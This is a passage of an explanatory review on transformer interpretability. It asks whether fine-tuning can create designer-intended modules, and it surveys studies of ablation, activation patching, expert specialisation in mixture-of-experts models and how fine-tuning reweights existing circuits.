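# Can fine-tuning give a pretrained transformer the internal modules its designers intend?

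## What would it mean for a transformer to have modules that someone intended?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It consists of many numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts until the network predicts text well. Engineers choose how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and what arithmetic each one performs, but training determines what the weights do. The parts that handle French grammar, chess openings, or the refusal of a dangerous request form during training, and they may sit in one place or be spread across the whole network. A module is a set of a model's parts that researchers treat as one unit. Its structure is intended if designers chose its boundary, its job, or both before the training began.

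People want such modules for practical reasons. An inspector who knows where a model stores its knowledge of pathogens doesn't have to search every layer. If that knowledge is only in one module, the model's owner can delete the module and release the rest. Deployment could also take less memory. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) point out in *EMO* that a user who needs only code or only mathematics must still load the entire model. To get these benefits, designers must do more than label some parts of the model as a module. Those parts have to do the intended job, and the rest of the model has to work without them.

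### The parts of a transformer

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In the standard account, set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), this vector then passes through the layers in turn, and each layer adds something to it. The residual stream is the running total, made up of the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

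The layers come in pairs. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head copies information from one token's position to another's. A feed-forward layer (or MLP) works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, puts it through a simple non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the result, to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

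This shared stream makes modules hard to isolate. A neuron in layer 3 has no direct connection to layer 30, but layer 30 reads the vector that layer 3 wrote to. Elhage and colleagues multiply one layer's output weights by any later layer's input weights and call the product "virtual weights", the effective connection between the two layers. Sorting one layer's neurons into groups leaves these connections in place, because all the groups write to the same vector. Isolation is possible in principle, since two heads can avoid interacting if they write to different subspaces of the stream, but space is limited. A single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

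Some newer models have a wider stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of large Chinese models, describes four parallel streams that each layer reads from and writes to in learned proportions. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a typical layer of the smaller model effectively uses about two of the streams, and that the dominant stream changes with depth, so the four streams do not act as four separate channels. Removing the direct mixing between streams raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 1.9% in the upper half of the network, against 41% in the lower half. The layers themselves still carry information between streams, since at 38% of the sites a layer mainly reads from one stream and mainly writes to another.

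### Pretraining, fine-tuning and experts

Pretraining is the first and longest training run. The model predicts the next token in text from a huge corpus, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is any later training, whether on example answers, on human preferences, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

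Fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a method that freezes them and trains small additions instead, so a layer that computed *Wx* now computes *Wx* + *BAx*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, *A* has 8 rows and *B* has 8 columns, and together they hold 65,536. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. In the usual setup, which *BaLoRA* (2026) restates, *B* starts at zero, so the addition has no effect at first, and after training engineers merge it into the original matrix as *W* + *BA*. LoRA limits how complicated the change can be, but *BA* can still alter every entry of *W*, and after the merge nothing in the matrix separates the addition from the original weights.

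One common design does come with boundaries. A mixture-of-experts model (MoE) replaces each feed-forward layer with many smaller networks, the experts, and a router. For a token with stream vector *x*, the router gives every expert *i* a probability *pᵢ*, picks the *k* experts with the highest, and ignores the others. Wang and colleagues write the layer's output as

output = Σ *pᵢEᵢ*(*x*) over the *k* chosen experts + Σ *Sⱼ*(*x*) over the shared experts,

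where the shared experts *Sⱼ* run on every token. Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few favourites, so training adds a penalty, *n* Σ *fᵢPᵢ*, in which *n* is the number of routed experts, *fᵢ* the fraction of tokens that expert *i* receives and *Pᵢ* its average probability. The larger *DeepSeek-V4* model has 384 routed experts and one shared expert in each such layer and uses six of the routed ones per token, which is how a model of 1.6 trillion weights gets by with 49 billion at a time. The purpose of all this is economy. Nobody tells an expert what to be expert in, and in standard models experts often follow surface patterns such as prepositions and punctuation.

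### Finding out what a part does

In an invented example, a model completes "The queen raised" with "her" and "The king raised" with "his". One attention head, H, copies the sex of the noun to the position of the verb. A neuron, N, in a later layer raises the score of "her" whenever that signal is female. Otherwise the model defaults to "his". H, N and the connection between them are the circuit for this task, meaning the subset of parts and connections that accounts for the behaviour.

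Ablation means switching a part off by replacing its output with zeros or, slightly better, with its average output over many texts. With H off, N stays inactive and the model continues "The queen raised" with "his". This shows that the model needed H, but not what for. H might equally have carried the fact that the subject is a person, or that the sentence is in English. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer a more controlled experiment. We run the model on "The queen raised" and store the output of H. Then we run it on "The king raised", but replace H's output with the stored one. If the answer flips from "his" to "her", H carries whatever distinguishes the two prompts, which differ only in "queen" and "king".

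Patching from the queen run into the king run tests whether H is sufficient to produce "her", and patching from the king run into the queen run tests whether H is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If a spare head does the same copying and N responds to either head, H is still sufficient, but removing it changes nothing. If N instead responds only when another head, V, also detects a verb, and we compare the queen prompt with a string of random words, H is necessary. But restoring H alone in the random string doesn't produce "her", because V has no verb to detect.

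Real models have backup components of this kind. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a circuit of 26 attention heads in the small language model GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences such as one in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody, where the model must supply "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes the circuit's two best-known groups, heads that supply the right name and heads that suppress the wrong one. When an experimenter ablates one of the heads that supply the name, a backup head takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups compensated for about 70% of the loss from such an ablation, so an important component can look rather unimportant when it is ablated.

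For a whole module, the same two questions become two tests. The first is to *keep only it*, switching off everything else to see whether the job still gets done. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, ran this test on a suspected circuit and treated it as the inverse of ordinary ablation. The second is to *remove only it*, switching the module off to see whether its job fails and the model's other abilities survive. Checking the other abilities matters as much as checking the job, since destroying a random layer will also stop a model from doing chemistry.

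The keep-only test is too harsh for a language model if everything outside the module is switched off. A chemistry module cannot write an answer without the parts that handle grammar, so experimenters leave some shared parts on. Wang, Bhagia and Min removed experts but kept the attention layers. They had pretrained their own model so that groups of experts could work alone. With only a quarter of its experts left, it lost about one percentage point on subject tests, while a standard MoE lost about ten.

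Neither test is conclusive by itself. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) insist in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an ablation supports a claim about that edit on the prompts tested. It does not show that the behaviour is located only in the ablated part. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, calls for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

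### Separation and specialisation

The word "modular" covers two properties, separation and specialisation, and a module can have one without the other. A module is separate to the extent that it exchanges little information with the rest of the network, and specialised to the extent that it serves only one kind of task or content.

A small network might have a left and a right block of neurons and answer questions in arithmetic and in French. In one version, both blocks receive every question, no connection runs between them, and the network adds up their outputs. Training may well leave each block with half of the arithmetic and half of the French. The blocks are then completely separate but not specialised, and removing the left one damages both subjects. In another version, the left block only calculates and the right block only translates, but many of the questions are sums written in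 French. The right block has to translate the numbers, pass them to the left block, and then put the total back into French. Each block has a single job, but the two exchange a lot of information.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested the first possibility. They built a network of two 25-neuron blocks and showed each block a different handwritten digit. Each block had to recognise its own digit and learn from the other block, roughly, whether the other digit was odd or even. They varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the blocks that were present, and computed a standard measure of separation, *Q* = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the blocks have no connections. At *Q* = 0.4, only one in nine possible connections remains, yet specialisation was still weak above that level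 and rose sharply only close to the maximum. Having fewer neurons, fewer connections and subtasks with little in common all encouraged specialisation. A 50-neuron network can hardly provide a threshold for transformers, but the result is enough to refute the assumption that separating modules makes them specialise.

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) make the same point about image classifiers in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*. Dividing a layer into blocks determines where the modules are without giving them particular functions. They add that earlier attempts penalised connections between blocks by rewarding clusterability (the share of a layer's squared weights that lies inside the chosen blocks), but did not reliably produce specialised blocks.

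Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) report the opposite case, distinct jobs without separate neurons, in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They test for double dissociation, a standard from neuroscience in which damage in one place impairs the first function and spares the second, and damage in another place does the reverse. They trained recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and examined two that had no computation in common. In one type of network, most neurons contributed to both tasks, and ablating the neurons more involved in one task than the other gave a dissociation score of 0.00. When they instead rotated the activation space and removed directions in it, each a pattern across many neurons, the score rose to 0.37. A more flexible transformation raised it to 0.47. An engineer who checked only individual neurons would have wrongly called this network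 unmodular, and could easily make the same mistake with a transformer's residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no special meaning.

### How much did the designers decide?

Designers can fix more or less of a modular structure in advance. At a minimum, they fix *only the division* into modules and let training determine what each module does. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) tested this approach on artificial data that followed known rules, with one module available for each rule. The modules did not always divide the rules among themselves. In one example, one module never became active while another covered two rules. These networks only slightly outperformed an undivided network, whereas a version in which the experimenters matched modules to rules by hand did better.

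In that hand-matched version, which shows the next degree, designers fix *the division and the jobs*. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies this approach to language models by training one expert for each domain, such as mathematics, code or safety, and combining them. Upgrading one domain does not require retraining the others, and later training in mathematics does not weaken the safety training. Wang, Bhagia and Min object that someone has to label the data, that the labels reflect human prejudices about where one subject ends and another begins, and that the finished model adapts badly to subjects nobody listed. *CORTEX* (2026) takes a middle course inside an ordinary model without experts. The data come sorted by domain, but the method learns from each domain's gradients (the corrections to the weights computed from its examples) which groups of weights to assign to that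 domain and which to share with others.

Designers who also fix the *interactions* decide what each module may pass to which others. For instance, they might require that the module that decides whether to refuse a request receives input only from the module that judges whether the request is harmful. The nearest existing work, known as causal abstraction, trains a network to match a causal diagram. The differences between these degrees matter a lot for safety. Merely dividing a network into modules helps someone who wants to delete knowledge of pathogens only if that knowledge happens to collect in one module and somebody then finds it.

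*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes architectural modularity, which engineers build into a system, from emergent modularity, which they encourage through the data and the training objective. Both are easiest to arrange before training starts, and EMO was trained from scratch, as were the networks of Béna and Goodman and of Mittal and colleagues. A pretrained transformer is harder to make modular because its circuits and their backups already exist, and they all communicate through the same stream. Can further training reorganize these circuits into modules with the boundaries, jobs or interactions that designers chose, while the model keeps its abilities? And do those modules pass the keep-only and remove-only tests better than the same parts of a control model, trained for equally long on the same data but without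 the ingredient meant to make it modular?

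## Are pretrained models modular already?

Any attempt to impose modules has to make a model more modular than a control model, which may already be quite modular. If ordinary pretraining already gathers mathematics in one set of parts and grammar in another, then finding such sets after special fine-tuning is little evidence that the fine-tuning created them. Studies from 2026 suggest that pretraining does much of this sorting on its own, but mostly among single neurons and much less among the larger parts that an engineer would find convenient to inspect or delete.

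### Dense models

In a dense model, every weight takes part in processing every token, so the design doesn't set any weights apart as a module. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for modules that had formed anyway, taking their hypothesis from neuroscience. The human brain has largely distinct networks for language, for formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, computer code), for reasoning about other people's minds, and for predicting how physical objects behave. Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks from these four domains and gave them to six open models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Each task uses pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible but need different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is".

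Activation patching would show which neurons matter, but it takes a separate run for each neuron, and these models have millions. The researchers used an approximation, attribution patching, which scores all neurons at once:

score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the altered prompt) × gradient,

where the gradient is the amount by which the model's preference for the right answer changes per unit of the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each unit adds 0.2 to the lead of "are" over "is". The neuron then scores 0.4. A neuron that reacts strongly to the plural but has no influence on the verb scores zero.

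For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between about 1,300 and 2,500 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For sets of equal size, this means two tasks in the same domain share a little under a quarter of their neurons, compared with about 6% for tasks in different domains. A clustering algorithm using only these overlaps recovered most of the four domains.

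The researchers then ran a version of the remove-only test. While a model worked on one task, they set the top neurons of another task to the values they would have had on the altered prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9% when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they did not. The size of this gap varied a lot between domains. Disabling language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on everything else, whereas disabling social reasoning neurons lowered it by only 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% in the remaining domains.

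The parallel with the brain is looser than these numbers might suggest because, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has tried many of the 46 tasks on people in a scanner. They assigned those tasks to brain networks by resemblance. Seven of the nine physical tasks also use the same template, two worked examples followed by a third case, and neurons that handle the template would look like neurons for physics. Other results count against this explanation. Sums in digits and sums in words draw on the same neurons, and arithmetic shares neurons with code. The older model GPT-2, which can handle the vocabulary of people and objects but can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a split between language and everything else, so similar wording alone evidently doesn't produce the finer divisions.

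Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their five models are smaller, with 2 to 4 billion weights. Their six tasks include addition, Boolean logic, school science questions at two levels of difficulty, and the exercise with John, Mary and the drink. For each of 1,000 prompts per task they took the top tenth of the model's parts, and they defined the task's circuit as the parts that recurred in at least half of the prompts. They then computed a specificity gap:

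gap for task A = accuracy lost on A without A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit.

When the parts were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, losing another task's circuit reduced performance on a task about as much as losing the task's own circuit. The average gap between the two drops was 0.7 percentage points.

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with single neurons as the parts, and the gap rose to 29.4 points. With a second attribution method, the gap was 5.4 points for the large parts and 26.8 for neurons. The models and tasks were the same, so the size of the part accounts for most of the conflict with Han and colleagues, who looked at neurons. A feed-forward layer in these models holds between 8,000 and 10,000 neurons, and switching it off disables those for addition along with those for grammar. In the 3-billion-weight version of Llama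 3.2, 17 parts appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, including 14 entire feed-forward layers, half of the model's total.

There are exceptions in both directions. The large parts that belonged to addition but not to the task paired with it were fairly specific, since removing them made the models lose 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Ablating the neuron circuit for the John and Mary task did not harm performance on that task. This is not very surprising, since the known circuit for it in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads.

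Neurons have a drawback of their own, which is that they are less consistent across prompts. Li and Subramani found that the median share of a prompt's circuit that recurs across the task is 88.6% when the circuit is made of heads and layers, but 3.9% when it is made of neurons. Two sums therefore rely largely on different neurons, although the few that recur matter a great deal. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the prompts of a task, so their sets of neurons describe the task on average and may miss much of what the model uses on any one prompt. Li and Subramani also tried the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many candidate concepts, only a few of which are active at once. In the one model they tested this way, the features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

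Researchers had already found groups of neurons in transformers. MoEfication (2022) divides each feed-forward layer of a trained dense model into equal-sized clusters of neurons with similar input weights. These neurons tend to be active together, so the model can do less computation by running only some of the clusters. This doesn't show how much of a layer's total weight lies inside the clusters. *Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) compared clusters of this kind with neurons that were unusually active on one type of text, and found that the two matched best in the early and late layers.

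Their main experiment used the language model Mistral 7B. They switched off the neurons most associated with one type of text until accuracy on that text fell by 20%, which took about 3.4% of all neurons on average. Switching off the neurons for medical papers also lowered accuracy on exam questions about anatomy, genetics and clinical knowledge, as one would hope. But switching off the neurons for philosophy papers cut accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% of normal, whereas switching off the neurons selected for the proceedings cut it only to 78%.

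Pochinkov and colleagues also applied their selection method to a network with random weights and found a partly similar pattern of overlaps. Some of what looks like organisation therefore comes from the data and the architecture rather than from learning. Han and colleagues used GPT-2 as their baseline, which is weak but trained, so their comparison doesn't show how much overlap their large models would have before training. Their ablation results are harder to attribute to data and architecture alone, since an untrained network has no accuracy to lose.

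### How to score an expert

A mixture-of-experts model already has boundaries between its experts, so the only remaining question is whether the experts have distinct functions. Researchers usually test this by running text from several domains through the model and recording how much weight the router gives each expert. Whether the experts count as specialised then depends on the comparison used.

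Suppose a layer has eight experts. On mathematics, the router gives 40% of its weight to expert A, 30% to B, 20% to C and 10% to the other five together. On law, it gives 40% to A, 30% to B, 2% to C and 28% to the rest. Someone who compares the two busiest experts in each domain finds the same pair and concludes that the layer has no specialists. Another person compares each expert's share across domains, finds that C gets ten times as much weight on mathematics as on law, and calls C a mathematics expert. Both describe the layer correctly, and a good part of the disagreement in 2026 comes from using different comparisons in this way.

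In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the busiest experts across subject domains in three open models with 64 or 128 routed experts per layer (OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B). They used exam questions from MMLU, sorted into nine domains. The sets of busiest experts for two domains had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.87. Within these sets they identified what they call a standing committee, a few experts in each layer that rank near the top in more than 80% of domains and keep a fairly steady rank. The committees in their representative layers had two to five members and took up to 70.5% of the router's weight. That maximum was in a DeepSeek-V2-Lite layer, where each of the four members received about 36 times as much weight as the average expert outside the committee. The committee formed even though DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared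 experts meant to take over the common work.

When the researchers suppressed the committee in a single layer of this model, correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model gave no answer in more than a third of cases. These experts clearly matter, but it is harder to tell how much more they matter than other experts, because the researchers did not systematically suppress random or equally busy experts for comparison. They list this omission among their limitations.

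A more serious doubt is that the committee may partly be a group of experts for starting an answer. By default, the analysis used the router's output at the last token of each question, and in a multiple-choice exam that token is likely to be the same cue for an answer whether the question is about law or chemistry. The usual penalty on uneven routing also makes it hard to see how four of 64 experts could take 70% of the weight on text in general. The committee's role seems somewhat wider, though, since a case study found its members handling words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" across domains.

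The title of Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, asks a question to which their answer is yes. They score expert *e* for domain *D* as

*g*(*e*) = *P*(*e* | *D*) × [*P*(specific | *e*) − *P*(common | *e*)].

The first factor is how often the router picks the expert on text from the domain. The bracket compares the share of the expert's tokens that strongly affect the model's predictions, which Do and colleagues call domain-specific tokens, with the share that hardly do. In each of ten models, with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters, they found the expert with the highest score for mathematics and tripled its routing weight. Results on a sample of mathematics questions improved by 3% to 45%.

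One expert can therefore make a large difference to a model's performance in mathematics. But the formula doesn't account for how often the router picks the same expert for law or biology, so a member of the standing committee could score as highly as a true specialist. Do and colleagues also compared the boosted models only with the unmodified ones, not with models in which another busy expert got the same boost. Their result is compatible with the existence of a standing committee, since the same expert can be vital to mathematics and to everything else.

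### What kind of job does an expert have?

Perhaps subjects such as mathematics and law are the wrong categories. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that an expert performs a narrow task, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They first trained simple classifiers, across 12 models and 58 concepts, to detect a concept from only a few neurons. Classifiers limited to a single neuron did markedly better in MoE models than in dense ones, and the smaller the share of experts the router picked, the better they did.

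They then studied several hundred whole experts. For each one, they gave a language model the 20 passages on which the expert added most to the residual stream and asked it to describe the expert's job in one sentence. A second language model used the description to predict which new passages would activate the expert. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. One expert in OLMoE continues patent and legal documents, another completes the rules of role-playing games, and one in Qwen3 responds to Iran's administrative geography.

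To check that these experts influence the output, Herbst and colleagues wrote new prompts from the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the matching expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. They also report that on prompts for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. Their argument depends on the matching prompts, because the 80% figure is not good evidence of selectivity. OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts per token, so an expert picked at random is left out for 87.5% of tokens.

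Herbst and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into clusters, from 10 broad ones to 5,000 narrow ones, and measured how far the words that each expert promotes depart from the average for its layer. In the late layers of OLMoE, the departure was much larger for the narrow clusters. Finer categories tend to raise such a score anyway, so the low score for broad clusters is better evidence that the experts' jobs are narrow. An expert that covered a whole subject should stand out in the broad clusters too.

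A description based on an expert's 20 strongest passages may capture only one of its jobs, and Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found evidence that most experts have several. They studied OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For each expert in a late layer, they selected the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predict when the router will pick it, and sorted the features into about 50 topics. The 20 features should all fall in one topic if the expert has a single coherent domain, and would cover 16.6 topics on average if they were assigned at random. The actual averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, so an expert's features are only loosely related.

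Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why training might bundle unrelated topics in this way. The first is that it reduces interference. Tax law and birdsong rarely appear together, so an expert that handles both can use the same neurons for each with little confusion, which would be harder with tax law and company law. The second is the load-balancing penalty. If a training batch contains only a few subjects and the penalty requires tokens to be spread evenly across all experts, the router has to scatter each subject over many experts.

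Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain routing without mentioning subjects at all. A router computes its scores by multiplying the token's vector *h* by a matrix *P*. For any two tokens,

‖*Ph*₁ − *Ph*₂‖ ≤ ‖*P*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖,

so tokens with nearly the same vector must get nearly the same scores. (The researchers prove a tighter bound, which concentrates on the directions in which the vectors vary most.) The reverse does not hold, because *P* can turn very different vectors into similar scores. Measurements on five models fit this picture. Whatever specialisation an expert has thus comes from how the preceding layers arrange the vectors, and to explain the expert one has to explain that arrangement.

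The same algebra shows how load balancing affects routing. Suppose that every vector in a batch is the sum of a common part *μ* and an individual part. For the experts to be used evenly, *Pμ* must add roughly the same amount to every expert's score, so *μ* no longer affects which experts are chosen. If a small batch happens to be all about medicine, *μ* includes whatever marks a text as medical, and the load-balancing penalty tends to stop that information from affecting the choice. The three researchers suggest that something like this may explain why models lose their specialisation when training balances the load over small batches.

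The researchers took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 different models, ran them through three MoE models, and compared the experts that did 80% of the work. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of these experts, which is no more than one model's solutions to two different problems shared. Routing evidently depends on how a text is written at least as much as on which problem it solves. But all the problems were mathematical, so the result doesn't show whether mathematics and law use different experts. The researchers did find a difference in expert use between a corpus of mathematics and a corpus of general web text.

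They also warn that keep-only tests can mislead. In the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, they could discard 20 of the 32 experts and barely affect how well the model predicted the text of a prompt, but those experts turned out to be important once the model began to answer.

### Neurons inside experts

If the size of the part settled the dispute about dense models, it may help here too. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored the individual neurons inside the experts of six models. Their score for a neuron on a domain is

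*I* = √(Σ (*p* × *a*)²) × ‖*w*‖,

where *p* is the expert's routing weight for a token, *a* the neuron's activation, *w* the vector that the neuron adds to the stream, and the sum runs over all tokens in the sample. It measures the size of the neuron's contribution, which is not the same as its effect on the answer, though ablations confirmed that the models rely on the top neurons.

Zhou and colleagues selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each kind of text, including chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of their selected neurons, and samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random choice would give about 6%. For each domain, 13–23% of experts held a disproportionate number of the neurons selected only for that domain, and together held 66–83% of them. The router also tended to send these experts more tokens from that domain.

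This partly reconciles the earlier findings. Experts favour some domains over others, so comparing an expert's share across domains reveals specialists. But experts also contain neurons for several domains, which is why nobody finds one that belongs to a single domain. Exclusive neurons make up only 28–40% of a domain's selected set. Multiplying the two ranges shows that roughly a fifth to a third of the neurons important to a domain are both exclusive to it and located in experts that favour it. Deleting those experts would also remove neurons that other domains use.

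The study also lends some support to the worry about templates. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free-form text on the same content, the selected neurons overlapped by only 35% on average, against 61–67% for two samples in the same format. Many of the "medical neurons" found with an exam may therefore have been selected because of the exam format rather than the medical content.

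### What a fine-tuner inherits

Most of this organisation is in place before fine-tuning begins. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance at successive points in training and found that the rankings changed greatly during pretraining. Between the first and last pretraining checkpoints they examined, the rankings correlated at only 0.34 for OLMoE and 0.45 for another open model, OpenMoE. Later training stages changed them much less. The largest of these later changes came when a base model first learned from example answers, and even then the rankings before and after correlated at 0.97 for OLMoE and 0.85 for a third model, Instella. Subsequent preference training left the rankings almost unchanged. None of these stages was designed to reorganise neurons, so we can't infer from these results how much a deliberate effort could.

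Longer pretraining does not necessarily make a model more modular. Li and Subramani followed a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model through pretraining and found that the parts it used for different prompts of the same task overlapped most within the first 32 billion tokens, and less after that.

A fine-tuner can use the existing structure without changing it. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied models that process both images and text. Many experts handled mostly images or mostly text. The vectors for image patches grouped by subject, such as medicine or satellite photography, while those for text grouped more by part of speech. To find the specialists, the researchers multiplied each expert's router weights by the matrix that converts the residual stream into word scores, then looked at the ten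 highest-scoring words. They counted an expert as medical if at least nine of those words related to medicine.

They then fine-tuned one of these models separately on mathematics, medicine and satellite images, each time freezing all experts except the relevant ones. This matched or exceeded full fine-tuning while updating only 22–47% of the weights, and it was four times as fast on average. Training the selected experts is evidently a good way to learn a domain, but these results don't show whether those experts can work without the rest of the model, or whether the rest can work without them. The standard MoE did badly in the keep-only test described earlier, unlike EMO.

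The inherited boundaries can also shift during fine-tuning, even if an engineer freezes the router and the medical experts to keep them in place. The router chooses experts based on the vectors it receives, so any change to an earlier layer can send medical tokens to other experts.

In ablations by Han and colleagues, neurons in the same domain of a dense model were already about ten times as important to one another's tasks as neurons from elsewhere, although nobody had intended this. A fine-tuning method that produces an arithmetic module with the same tenfold contrast may therefore have added nothing. To show that it added something, its designers would need either a larger contrast than in the control model or the same contrast within a boundary they chose in advance.

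## What does ordinary fine-tuning change inside a model?

Judging by the importance rankings in the previous section, most neurons that matter before ordinary fine-tuning still matter afterwards. But a neuron can keep its rank even if its function changes or its output goes to different places. Several research groups make a stronger claim. They argue that fine-tuning mostly reweights the circuits a model already has, strengthening some, weakening others and changing which inputs activate them. If this held for every kind of further training, nobody could give a pretrained transformer modules that it did not already have in some form.

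### The same circuit in a better model

The claim goes back largely to Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), who studied how language models keep track of objects in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and end with "Box F contains the". The open model Llama-7B completes 66% of them correctly. Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA, completes 82% correctly, although its training data included nothing about boxes. Prakash and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-7B on the same data without LoRA to produce FLoat-7B.

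In the original Llama, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups that work in sequence. The first group gathers information about each box's part of the sentence. The second determines the right object's position in the list, and the third carries this position to the end of the prompt. The last group, the "value fetchers", looks up the word at that position and raises its score. The researchers then ran a keep-only test in all the models, ablating every head outside the circuit but leaving the feed-forward layers on.

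| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic (LoRA) | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 1% at most. The original model's circuit evidently survives fine-tuning, and in Goat it alone outperforms the whole of Llama. But it scores nine or ten points below the full arithmetic models. When the researchers searched those two models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, which contain roughly all of the original 72. They report that the additional heads do the same jobs as the old ones. But fine-tuning did more than reweight the circuit, since it more than doubled in size.

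To find out which step had improved, the researchers introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching keeps the model fixed and changes the input. The new method keeps the input fixed and changes the model:

1. Run Goat on a prompt and store the outputs of a chosen group of heads.
2. Run Llama on the same prompt, but replace the outputs of the same heads with the stored ones.
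3. Let Llama's remaining layers finish the computation, and compare its accuracy with its usual 66%.

This can only help if both models encode the information in the same way, and they did, though fine-tuning could easily have changed the encoding. Llama performed as well as Goat with Goat's value fetchers, and also improved a good deal with Goat's position-carrying heads. The first result doesn't show that fine-tuning mainly improved the value fetchers, because they come last in the circuit and their output already reflects any improvement in the heads before them. All of the gain passes through the value fetchers, but training may have produced much of it in those earlier heads.

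### Wrappers

Researchers never know exactly what a large language model could do before fine-tuning. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by writing the abilities into the model themselves. They used Tracr, which translates a short program into transformer weights. One program counts how often a letter, such as *a*, occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b* instead.

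The researchers planted a regularity in the training strings: the number of *b*s exceeds the number of *a*s by a fixed amount *q*. If *q* is 3, the model can get every such example right by counting the *a*s, as before, and adding 3. A model that does this will answer 5 for a new string with two *a*s and nine *b*s, when the correct answer is 9. Jain and colleagues write the old ability as a function *f* and the learned addition as *g*, so the fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)). They call *f* strongly relevant to the new task if some *g* makes this correct for every input the task allows, and weakly relevant if it works only on the training examples, as when the model counts *a*s to get the number of *b*s.

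For weakly relevant abilities, the researchers could often locate *g*, which they call a wrapper, in a few neurons or layers in the second half of the network. Pruning a handful of weights or neurons removed the wrapper, and the model went back to counting *a*s. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could still recover the old answer from the fine-tuned model. A few training steps on the old task also restored the old behaviour. The researchers found similar effects in small transformers trained on artificial grammars and in language models trained on simple children's stories.

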